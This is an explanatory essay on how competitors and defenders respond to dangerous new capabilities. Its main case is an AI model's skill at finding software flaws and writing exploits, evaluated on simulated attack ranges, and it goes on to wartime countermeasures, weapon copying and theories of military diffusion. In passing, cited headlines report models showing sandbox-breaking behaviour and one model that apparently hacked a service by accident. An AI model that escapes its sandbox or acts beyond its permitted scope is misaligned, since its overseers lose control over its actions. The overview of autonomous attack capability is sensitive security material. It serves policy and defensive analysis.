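# How rivals and defenders respond to a dangerous new AI capability

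## What choices does a dangerous new AI capability leave rivals?

When one company, state or criminal group gains a dangerous capability before anyone else, the others can build defences, develop the same capability, steal it, or try to stop its holder from using or spreading it. Armies have faced this choice with new weapons, and computer security teams have faced it whenever hacking tools leaked. It now arises with artificial intelligence too, because frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, sometimes turn out to have skills that are both useful and harmful.

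The AI case with the most public evidence began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model could find flaws in the world's most important software and write working attacks on them, and declined to put it on general sale.

An AI model of this kind consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and outsiders can only send requests to its service, so the developer can refuse a request or cut off a user. With an open-weight model, anyone may download, run and modify the weights, and the developer cannot take them back.

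A software flaw, or "vulnerability", is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the owner did not allow. An exploit is working code that uses the flaw. A patch is a correction that the program's maintainers publish, and it protects only users who install it. A zero-day is a flaw that the people who could fix it do not yet know about.

### What Anthropic claimed and what the first test found

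Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, on the same day.

One example is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. OpenBSD keeps a list of the stretches of data that the other computer in a connection has not yet confirmed receiving. When a confirmation came in, the code checked that the end of the confirmed stretch was plausible, but not the start. An attacker could send a start value so far off that the arithmetic overflowed, and the computer treated the same number as both below one limit and above another. It then deleted the only entry on its list, tried to write to that entry, and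 crashed. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and got this flaw and several dozen other findings.

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit for it, and Mythos Preview improved more on the second step. Carlini and colleagues had earlier asked Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, to write exploits for flaws that Mozilla had already patched in its Firefox browser. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits, though the test setup left out the sandbox that confines a web page's code in a real browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one the next morning.

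Outsiders could check little of this in April. Maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of its reports so that it could later prove it had them. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. The model found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, because the kernel has several layers of defence.

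Anthropic limited access to the model because it expected others to have the same capability soon, possibly including some with no commitment to using it safely. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model first to selected companies and maintainers of critical software so that they could fix the flaws they found before others had the capability.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, ran the first independent test of Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. On separate expert-level puzzles,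 which no model could solve before April 2025, it succeeded 73% of the time.

The simulated network was an easy target. It had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given a way in, and said it could not tell how the model would do against good defences.

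### How new was it?

Sceptics soon objected that Anthropic was exaggerating. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests and no catastrophe followed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached different conclusions about the two skills.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of exploit-writing ability and found Mythos Preview roughly 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Part of the disagreement about how the two models compared arose because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. The difference shows up in AISI's tests. In its first report,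 the model failed on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial equipment. By June, AISI had reported that the stronger version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

The evidence that the model outperforms earlier ones is less clear for finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of high-severity and critical flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The model may not explain all of that rise, because Anthropic had also put up to $100 million of free usage into the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. AISLE, a security startup, reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw that somebody else has already found is easier than discovering it. Curl, a heavily audited piece of networking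 software, provides stronger evidence against a large improvement. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners, and Mythos Preview found one more low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

Epoch AI thinks the model's edge in finding flaws lies mostly in fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity, both of which save human reviewers' time. This fits what others saw. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy analysis, counts Opus 4.6 as a notable jump already in February. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. It shortened that estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both estimates. Mythos Preview was therefore a large advance in an area where several companies were already making progress, and anyone deciding how to respond also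 had to consider the models that would follow.

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described tests on a simulated network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, whereas OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. A typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The proviso about weak defences is therefore less important, but it still partly applies. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and some of Windows' protections, no security team was watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models access to internal services that should have been harder to reach. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can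 reliably break into any hardened organisation.

### Six responses

Someone who lacks such a capability, and knows that another party has it, can do roughly six things, several of them at once:

- Build a countermeasure, that is, a change in equipment, software or conduct that reduces what the capability can achieve. Mozilla spent 2026 hardening Firefox with successive Claude models, and one of its engineers said in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that each round left fewer and subtler flaws to find.
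- Rebuild the capability independently. OpenAI did so within months: Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* puts GPT-5.6 Sol next to Mythos as a very large leap over the earlier trend.
- Take it, by theft or from a leak. Anthropic says that outsiders practise illicit distillation on Claude, which means training another model on Claude's answers so that it picks up some of the same abilities.
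- Adopt what others release. Anyone may download Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model whose skill at writing exploits British and American government testers measured in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).
- Block the holder. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, imagine a state that is permanently behind in AI and considers crippling its adversary's programme before the adversary can profit from it.
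- Negotiate. In the same scenario the leading state can choose an international agreement that keeps the two roughly level.

The state that is behind can also wait, as Pruet and colleagues note. Waiting does it little harm if somebody is about to release an equivalent capability, but a great deal if whoever already has the capability attacks first.

People use "leak" for very different losses, and not all of them let a rival take a capability. In *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein expects efforts at containment to fail, partly because Anthropic accidentally published 512,000 lines of its own code on 31 March. But nobody can run Claude with that code alone, because they would also need the model's weights. His other reason, that leading companies have usually reproduced one another's capabilities within months,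 is stronger. Reports in April put OpenAI about six months behind.

How an actor should respond depends on what it wants. Competitors want the capability itself, while defenders want protection from it and may not care whether they ever have it. A hospital that installs every patch on the day it appears has responded well to Mythos without using an AI model. A rival developer that trains an equal model has also responded well by its own standard, but the hospital now faces two such models instead of one.

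Many actors are both rivals and defenders. Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic in developing AI models, but they also maintain software that billions of people depend on, so they joined Project Glasswing and used a competitor's model to look for flaws in their own products. Similarly, a government that wants to protect its power grid from exploits may also want exploits for its intelligence service. For such actors, rebuilding the capability can also serve as a defense, because the same model can find flaws for attackers to exploit or for defenders to fix.

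### What shapes the choice

Using some capabilities reveals them to others. An exploit has to reach the victim's machine to work, and the victim may then be able to capture and study it. Defenders also reveal information when they release a patch. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch as a roadmap to the flaw it corrects, since an attacker can compare the old and new code to find the mistake. Machines stay vulnerable until they receive the patch, and the time between a fix becoming visible and reaching users is called the patch gap.

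Carlini and colleagues tested this on the Linux kernel. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. One of the more difficult exploits took less than a day and cost less than $2,000. A countermeasure can therefore help the attacker until users install it.

Rivals can learn much less about the model that wrote the exploits. A captured exploit contains none of the model's weights and shows little about how its developer trained it. Rivals who can query the model can partly copy it through distillation, which needs only the model's answers. This is one reason a developer might restrict access even to a closed model.

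Copying also takes resources, and the amount depends on what is being copied. A finished exploit takes almost none to reuse. Stolen weights need hardware to run on, and without the weights a competitor has to train its own frontier model. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and that Anthropic did not train it specifically for this. If that is right, there is no separate method for a spy to steal, and any developer whose models get good enough at programming will probably develop the same skill, whether it means to or not. Pruet and colleagues similarly observe that improvements in mathematics, coding and writing have tended to arrive together, so whoever crosses one threshold first may well cross many.

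An actor that has the capability may still be unable to use it. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the organisation absorbs it. Absorbing it takes money, skills and organisation, which together make up an actor's adoption capacity. Untrained staff have asked for exploits and received them overnight, which suggests that an attacker may need less of this capacity than before.

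Rivals' choices also depend on whether the capability can help defend against itself. Better sensors for detecting submarines, an example from Pruet and colleagues, do nothing to hide submarines. But the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at exploiting software flaws also made it better at patching them. Carlini and colleagues recall that people worried fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until something breaks, would help attackers. They did, but they are now a standard tool of defence. Anthropic expects language models to become one too in the long run, but concedes that attackers could have the advantage first. The weak point in defence is the time people need to write, check and install patches. Goldstein reports that power plants and water systems often go years without an update.

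Pruet and colleagues give a similar list of properties for relations between states: capability thresholds that upset deterrence, the resources that decide who can keep up, and the ways an advantage spreads and erodes. If AI's benefits grow gradually with investment, a state that is behind loses more by attacking the leader than by tolerating the gap, but if a small lead can suddenly become decisive, attacking early starts to look rational. Their two-state scenario works through only these two cases, though they also mention "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary abilities in narrow areas such as computer security. Mythos Preview looks closest to the spiky case. It was perhaps seven months ahead in writing exploits and ahead by an unclear margin in finding flaws, which gave rivals good reason to hurry with their patches and their own models, but probably not enough reason to attack anyone.

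## How quickly have defenders countered new weapons?

How much hurrying helps depends on how long a countermeasure takes to build and install. The examples with the most precise dates come from war, because navies and air forces recorded their losses each night and historians can now compare both sides' documents.

### The magnetic mine

Most naval mines in 1939 floated on a cable and exploded when a ship touched them. Minesweepers towed a wire that cut the cable. A magnetic mine lies on the seabed, with no cable to cut. A needle inside it sets off the charge when a ship's steel changes the magnetic field above, and the explosion from underneath often breaks the ship's keel.

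On 3 and 4 October 1939, mines hit two ships off Swansea in a channel that sweepers had cleared many times. *Minesweeping in the Second World War* (Stanley, 2020) dates the Royal Navy's knowledge that Germany was laying magnetic mines to these losses. But a sweeper can set off such a mine from a safe distance only if its crew knows what change in the magnetic field will trigger it. To learn this, the navy needed an undamaged mine, which it did not get for seven weeks. In five days of November alone, mines hit fifteen merchant ships, according to *Fighting the Secret Weapons*, a British account written during the war.

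On the night of 22 November, sentries at Shoeburyness on the Thames Estuary saw a German aircraft drop something into shallow water. Lieutenant-Commander Ouvry and three colleagues from HMS Vernon, the navy's mine school, walked out to it at low tide the next day with non-magnetic tools and removed the detonators. (Stanley dates this a day later.) After the mine reached Vernon, experts there worked out its mechanism in twelve hours.

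The British already had most of a defence against magnetic mines. Shipyards degaussed ships by winding a cable around each hull and running a current through it to cancel the ship's magnetism. At one point they used 1,200 miles of cable a week. For smaller ships, the navy used a cheaper method, dragging a cable carrying about 2,000 amps up the side of the hull. The effect wore off, but crews could treat 400 ships in four days before the Dunkirk evacuation. In January 1940 the navy also began trials of the "LL" sweep, a floating cable that created a magnetic field behind the towing ship. In March it decided to fit the LL to every sweeper that could carry it.

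The navy took seven weeks to recover a mine, about a day to understand it and roughly four months to start fitting a good sweep everywhere. *Fighting the Secret Weapons* reasonably calls the recovery a turning point, but ships kept sinking. Britain lost 90,000 tonnes of shipping to mines in January, and Stanley puts the total number of ships lost by the end of April at 133.

Britain was quick partly because it had used magnetic mines itself in 1918 and was developing new ones. The Engineer's *November 1945* traces degaussing back to the studies of ships' magnetism behind Britain's own mines. The captain of the German warship Graf Spee had wrongly told a prisoner that the British would have to start where Germany had started eight years before. Still, Britain could have been better prepared. A 1919 report, quoted in *The Sea Approaches and Coastal Waters*, a chapter of Stephen Roskill's official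 history, had urged constant experiments on ways to destroy magnetic and acoustic mines. Twenty years later the naval budget left out the money for a ship to do this work.

Germany started using magnetic mines too early. It showed Britain how they worked before it had enough of them to close the ports. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, says Germany had originally ordered 50,000 but still had only about 1,500 in the spring of 1940.

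German engineers then changed the trigger. In May 1940 they introduced mines that responded to the opposite polarity, so sweepers had to cover the same water twice. By August some mines armed themselves only after a delay, or let a set number of ships pass before exploding, so a channel that looked clear might not be. In October the Germans introduced acoustic mines, which respond to a ship's noise. British observers suspected the mines were acoustic because minelaying aircraft were switching off their engines and the ships being hit were fast ones. The navy told ships in shallow water to keep below nine knots, which made them easier targets for aircraft and submarines. At the end of the month it recovered an acoustic mine on the Welsh coast, and by the end of the year it was widely fitting sweepers with a vibrating hammer loud enough to set off the mines.

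### The radio beams

In the summer of 1940, German bombers used radio beams to find British cities at night. In the first system, Knickebein, a transmitter on the continent sent out two overlapping beams, one carrying Morse dots and the other dashes. A pilot flying down the middle heard a steady tone, and a beam from a second station crossed his path where he should drop his bombs. The bombers picked up the beams with a receiver they already carried for landing in bad weather, so the British could learn little about the system from examining a wreck.

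R. V. Jones, a physicist in Air Ministry intelligence, worked out the Knickebein system from prisoners' remarks, papers found in crashed aircraft and a decoded message. On 21 June an RAF search aircraft found its beams. The RAF began jamming them with adapted hospital equipment, then built purpose-built transmitters, and by the autumn German crews could no longer rely on Knickebein.

The Luftwaffe turned to X-Gerät, which used higher frequencies and several crossing beams. A specialist unit used it to mark targets with fires for the other bombers. By November the RAF had jammers for X-Gerät too, but on the night of the Coventry raid, 14 November, the jammers sent a tone of the wrong pitch, and a filter in the German receivers removed it. The raid killed more than 500 people. A bomber carrying X-Gerät had come down on the Dorset coast eight days earlier, and British engineers corrected the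 pitch after examining its receiver.

Y-Gerät, the third system, needed only one beam. The bomber returned a signal to its ground station, which calculated the bomber's distance from the delay. Jones had expected a system like this, and the BBC's idle television transmitter in London happened to cover the right frequency. The RAF used it to also return the signal, which gave the Germans false distances. This counter was ready almost as soon as the Luftwaffe used Y-Gerät on a large scale, in early 1941.

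The British countered each new beam system faster than the last, because the RAF already had people and receivers assigned to the search and a good idea of what to look for. These counters protected some cities better than others. German crews could find London without any beam. The heavy night raids ended in May 1941 because Germany moved its forces east to attack the Soviet Union.

### Holding a weapon back

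A strip of foil half as long as a radar's wavelength gives a strong echo, and a cloud of such strips hides the aircraft flying through it. British scientists had shown by the spring of 1942 that this worked. The RAF, which called the strips Window, held them back for more than a year because anyone who found one could copy it with foil and scissors, and Britain's own night defences depended on radar. German engineers had made the same discovery, and the Luftwaffe suppressed it for the same reason.

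The RAF first dropped Window, strips of foil that confused German radar, over Hamburg on 24 July 1943. It lost 12 of 791 bombers, far fewer than usual. The Luftwaffe adapted within weeks, sending up more single-seat day fighters to attack by the light of searchlights and fires, without radar guidance. It also modified its ground radars to tell moving aircraft from drifting foil. Over the following months it fitted its night fighters with a new radar, SN-2, which used a longer wavelength that the existing strips did not affect. In the raids on Berlin between November 1943 and March 1944, the RAF lost 5.8% of the bombers it sent. Window had given it perhaps half a year of much safer flying. Had the RAF started using Window in 1942, it might have had that half-year sooner, but fewer bombers would have benefited and Britain would have had weaker defences against German foil.

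Germany also held back its pressure mine, which responds to the drop in water pressure under a moving ship, an effect that minesweepers find very hard to imitate. Germany developed the mine in 1943 but, according to NavWeaps, did not use it until the night after the Normandy landings of 6 June 1944, for fear that the Allies would capture and copy it. The Allies had in fact developed their own and were not using it either. *Operation Neptune*, a history from the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, says Germany had held back the great majority of these mines when the invasion fleet crossed. The ships carrying 130,000 soldiers to the beaches that day got through without loss. Stanley says the Allies had no effective counter to the pressure mine and that it slowed their build-up in the following weeks, but by then the army was ashore.

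If a counter always arrives a fixed time after a weapon's first use, the weapon is effective for a fixed number of weeks, and its owner should wait to use it until those weeks matter most. But while the owner waits, the enemy may find the idea independently, which would shorten the effective period, or the best moment may pass, as it did off Normandy.

Defenders have a smaller version of this problem, since installing a counter can reveal it. British censors kept degaussing secret until 7 March 1940, when the liner Queen Elizabeth arrived in New York and reporters noticed an odd wire around her hull. *A Strong Counter-Blow* (1940), in New Zealand's Manawatu Standard, argued that Germany might have gone on wasting mines for months if the secret had held.

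### What a captured specimen was worth

On 13 July 1944, a German night fighter landed by mistake at RAF Woodbridge in Suffolk. It carried an SN-2 radar and a receiver called Flensburg, which German fighters had used for months to home in on the radar that RAF bombers carried in their tails to warn of fighters behind them. The RAF removed the tail radar and dropped longer strips of foil to confuse SN-2. Germany's next step was a night-fighter radar with a much shorter wavelength, but it entered service only in April 1945, and only about 25 sets were used.

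Germany had built Flensburg after a capture of its own. An RAF bomber carrying the tail radar, called Monica, crashed in German-held territory in February 1943, a week after Monica entered service. Capturing a specimen did not always lead to a quick counter:

| What the defender captured | When | Counter | Time until in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SN-2 radar (Britain) | July 1944 | Longer foil strips | Weeks |
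| Acoustic mine (Britain) | October 1940 | Vibrating hammer | About 2 months |
| Magnetic mine (Britain) | November 1939 | LL sweep | About 4 months |
| Monica radar (Germany) | February 1943 | Flensburg receiver | About a year |
| Würzburg radar parts (Britain) | February 1942 | Carpet jammer on bombers | More than 18 months |

A specimen tells engineers what they have to defeat, much as a captured exploit can show a maintainer which flaw to fix. They still have to make the counter and install it. The quick ones used foil, cable or a hammer. Carpet and Flensburg were new electronic devices that somebody had to design, manufacture and fit to aircraft. Urgency probably mattered as well, because the mines were threatening to close the Port of London. Five cases cannot separate these causes, but capture alone clearly did not guarantee speed. (Copying a captured weapon is a harder task than countering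 it, and a later section deals with that.)

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced a longer series of moves and countermoves, many of which took weeks or months. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri based partly on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, divides the development of front-line drones between 2022 and 2025 into eight phases.

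In the spring of 2022, Ukrainian troops used shop-bought quadcopters to spot Russian columns up to 10 km away. Russia brought up trucks with jammers, which drown out the radio link between pilot and drone. By autumn the Ukrainians had added amplifiers, remote antennas and second batteries. Cheap first-person-view (FPV) attack drones, which a pilot steers into the target through the drone's own camera, appeared in early 2023. During that year jammers shrank from several tons to between 1 and 30 kg, and signals units listened for the frequencies drones were using so they could jam only those. Pilots responded by changing frequency, sometimes many times during a flight.

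Fibre-optic control avoided this contest. The drone unwinds a thin cable behind it and sends its video down the cable, so there is no radio link to jam or detect. The cable also makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to fly. Ukraine had experimented with the idea since 2022 but struggled to produce such drones in quantity. Russia saw the idea and expanded production from November 2024. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, a newsletter on the war's weapons, reports that both sides used fibre-optic drones in large numbers in 2025, with Russia ahead. Ukraine had revealed the method before it could use it on a large scale, as Germany had with its first magnetic mines.

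Machine vision is another way around jamming. Software on the drone recognises the target in the camera image and steers the last part of the flight without the pilot. Kostiuk and colleagues report that even simple versions hit moving vehicles more often than a pilot steering by hand. They describe most of this software as narrow assistance, with people still deciding whether to kill.

Kostiuk and colleagues call the jamming race obsolete since fibre-optic drones arrived, but elsewhere they say only that the drones' cables have partly neutralised jamming equipment. The weaker claim fits the other evidence better. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes Russia moving important systems farther from the front and protecting them with electronic warfare, which would make little sense if jamming no longer worked.

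Soldiers have fallen back on physical defences against drones that they cannot jam. The Atlantic Council, another think tank, lists shotguns, barriers, radar tripwires and acoustic sensors, and concludes that none is a general solution. Behind the front line, Ukraine fired expensive missiles at cheap attack drones early in the war, but could not keep this up. It has since moved to passive sensors, mobile gun crews and interceptor drones cheap enough to use against other drones. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* credits the interceptors with greatly weakening Russian attacks since January 2026, especially those by slow drones such as the Shahed. The Institute for the Study of War thinks Ukraine has regained the overall drone advantage, and expects Ukraine's current methods to work until Russia adapts.

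Rising prices for fibre-optic cable have also helped Ukraine, without any new Ukrainian invention. The Kyiv Independent reports that a 50 km spool, once about $300, now costs around $2,500, while a whole radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350. The price rise has hurt Russia more because it depends more on the cable.

Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the research organisation CNA, told CEPA that both sides were developing new drones and defences every two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko put the typical cycle of adaptation at a few months, and sometimes a few weeks. Both men follow the war closely, but neither estimate is backed by a set of dated cases. The Australian Army Research Centre also describes adaptation speeding up, based on interviews conducted between 2024 and 2026.

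The estimates probably mix changes of very different sizes. A unit can switch frequencies in days or weeks. Eight phases in about four years works out at one every six months. Fibre-optic drones, which spread in late 2024, still had no general counter after NATO made them the central theme of its 2025 Innovation Challenge. A figure of "two weeks" for the speed of defence in Ukraine therefore applies to the small adjustments.

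A working counter also has to be produced and distributed before most troops have it. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a description of Ukrainian products going from prototype to the front within weeks. Russia seems to innovate more slowly, according to GIS Reports, but it deploys proven ideas in volume. Ukraine may well build a working counter first, while Russia is the first to equip most of its troops with one.

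### Weapons that met no quick counter

The mine at Shoeburyness and the beams are famous partly because the defenders won, and people on the winning side told the stories first. *Fighting the Secret Weapons*, written while Britain still needed encouragement, says there is "a parry to every thrust". Jones later described the beams in a popular memoir. Estimates of how long defenders take to respond will be too short if they are based on such accounts.

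The pressure mine is an obvious example of a weapon that defenders did not counter quickly. Nobody could shoot down the V-2 rockets that Germany fired at London and Antwerp from September 1944, and the attacks stopped only when Allied armies pushed the launching crews out of range. The SN-2 radar had guided German fighters for months before one of them landed in Suffolk, where the British could examine it. Stanley notes that even the LL sweep, which had worked since 1940, was proving worryingly ineffective against the last magnetic mines of 1945.

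Several of the successes also depended on luck. One German aircrew dropped its mine where the tide would uncover it, and another landed at the wrong airfield. If the first crew had flown a little farther out over the estuary, the Royal Navy would have kept losing ships to a weapon it had identified but could not sweep. Defenders cannot control when the enemy makes a mistake, but they can improve their chances of benefiting from one, as the navy did by keeping a team and its tools ready to leave at an hour's notice.

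## When can a captured weapon be copied?

A navy that recovers an enemy mine can learn to sweep it without being able to manufacture one. To copy the mine, the navy would have to make every part in quantity, and well enough that the whole weapon works. Between 1945 and about 1960, Soviet engineers copied an American bomber, atomic bomb and missile. But the three efforts cost very different amounts, and some later copiers have struggled despite better access to foreign technology, so these cases are weak evidence that no lead in weapons lasts long.

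### Three Soviet copies

In 1944, three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft. The B-29 had pressurised cabins, remote-controlled guns and far more range than any bomber the Soviets were mass-producing. In June 1945, Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy it. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, flew another and kept the third as a reference, while about 900 factories and institutes worked on the parts.

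American mills rolled aluminium sheet in fractions of an inch and Soviet mills in millimetres, so Tupolev's engineers often had to choose between extra weight and less strength. For the engine, one of the hardest parts, they used the Soviet ASh-73 instead of copying the American one. Soviet designers had developed this large engine, which suited the new bomber, from American Wright engines that the Soviet Union had built under licence in the 1930s.

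The copy, called the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947 and entered service in 1949. Soviet factories built 847. The plane could not reach most of the United States and return, and by 1949 jet fighters could easily catch it.

Copying the missile was a much smaller job. On 24 September 1958, Taiwanese fighters fired American Sidewinders at Chinese MiGs near the Taiwan Strait. By the usual account, one missile hit a MiG without exploding, and the pilot landed with it stuck in his aircraft. China passed it on to the Soviet Union. A Sidewinder is a tube less than 3 metres long. A detector in the nose senses the heat of the target's engine, and a spinning gyroscope keeps the detector steady while the missile steers. Notched wheels on the tail fins spin in the airflow and stop the missile from rolling. Soviet engineers already had bulkier missiles of their own, and they learned simpler ways to do the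 same jobs by studying the Sidewinder. Their copy, the K-13, entered service in about two years. China began producing its own version, based on the Soviet one, only later in the 1960s.

Soviet engineers working on the atomic bomb had documents instead of a specimen. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence in 1945. In this design, explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of excerpts from Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, reports that Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet project, was reading a new batch of about 3,000 pages of other material in September 1944. A physicist who joined the intelligence service after the war found about 10,000 pages in its safes.

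Even with these documents, the Soviet Union had to make its own plutonium. This required a large reactor, many tons of very pure uranium and graphite, and a chemical plant to separate the plutonium from highly radioactive fuel. The country had little uranium at first, so it seized about 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany, then opened or expanded mines in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. A small experimental reactor started up in December 1946, and the first production reactor followed in June 1948. American intelligence estimated in 1950 that the project employed between 330,000 and 460,000 people, most of them in mining.

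The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Its scientists had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, but they tested the American design first because they knew it worked. Historians often estimate that espionage saved them a year or two. It could not save much more, because designing the bomb took less time than producing the plutonium.

### Cost and organisation

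In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz tries to explain who adopts military innovations. His adoption-capacity theory starts from two requirements, money and organisational change. The money needed depends on the price of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. An innovation is also hard to adopt if it requires an armed force to change what it considers its main task, or if it threatens the people who run the force, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

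A weapon's cost and the reorganisation it requires affect who adopts it. Nuclear weapons are expensive but require relatively little reorganisation, so they have mostly widened the gap between major powers and everyone else. Suicide bombing is cheap but requires a group to change how it recruits, trains and plans. Horowitz uses this requirement to explain why al-Qaeda adopted suicide bombing while older and more bureaucratic groups such as the Provisional IRA did not. Carrier warfare is expensive and disruptive, so most navies have bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to counter carriers instead of trying to operate their own.

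The aircraft carrier also shows that having a weapon is not enough to use it well. Horowitz (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that Britain invented the carrier in 1918, but its admirals had made their careers in battleships and wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for the guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and worked out how to use a carrier as a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union later tried for decades to learn carrier warfare and failed. Horowitz wrote in 2018 that China, after two decades of work, was only starting to become competent at it. China has since put a third carrier into service, so the difficulty of learning carrier warfare delayed a rich and determined state but did not stop it.

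Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two scholars of military technology, disputed the evidence on suicide bombing in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for reviews of security research. Horowitz had used a group's age to measure how rigid it was. The Gillis argue that size is a better measure, and say that the corrected statistics do not support the theory. Their criticism does not affect the history of the carrier, but it illustrates how hard it is to measure organisational flexibility in advance. Horowitz concedes that arguments about culture risk becoming circular, because it is often unclear whether an organisation can adopt something until it tries.

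The theory also barely covers actors that want a weapon, can pay for it, and would know how to use it, but cannot make it work.

### Has complexity made copying harder?

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that copying a weapon beats inventing one only if the copier can fairly easily acquire the necessary laboratories, machine tools and skilled workers, and if the inventor's know-how can spread to the copier. Both conditions held for an industrial country around 1900. The Gillis think the growing complexity of weapons has since undermined both.

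A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Each new part can interfere with many others. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Parts must also fit more precisely. On a stealth aircraft, whose shape and coatings are designed to reflect very little radar energy, three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil the effect. Car factories could switch to making aircraft in the First World War, but few civilian factories today work to such standards.

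Their main evidence is a comparison of two rivalries. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that was faster than its predecessors and had the firepower of two or three of them. Germany was poorly prepared to respond. It had been building modern warships for little more than a decade, and Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, had obstructed work on turbines to keep costs down. German yards had known about the all-big-gun idea since 1903 but drew up obsolete designs until late 1905. Germany still matched the ship in three to five years. By 1911 even German firms without foreign partners were building modern turbines. Krupp's 6-inch armour was about as good as 8-inch British armour. The Gillis' figures for the Battle of Jutland in 1916 show that 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets.

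Horowitz explains the same episode differently. Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete, which hurt Britain most because it had the most of them, while Germany had no large old fleet to abandon. Both explanations can be true, and we cannot tell from this case which mattered more. Germany built comparable ships, but its navy still did not match Britain's because Britain kept building more battleships.

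China had several advantages in trying to match the American F-22 stealth fighter that Germany had lacked. Its economy and military budget were growing much faster, and foreign aerospace companies had set up factories there. It obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia in 1999. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of stealth fighters. China started its J-20 stealth fighter in the late 1990s and commissioned it in 2017. The J-20 took about twenty years, roughly as long as the F-22 had taken.

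The Gillis thought the J-20 was still inferior. Its sides and rear reflected too much radar, and the small wings near its nose increased the reflection from the front. China spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, but the engine intended for the J-20 exploded in a ground test in 2015. China had to use Russian engines or older Chinese ones.

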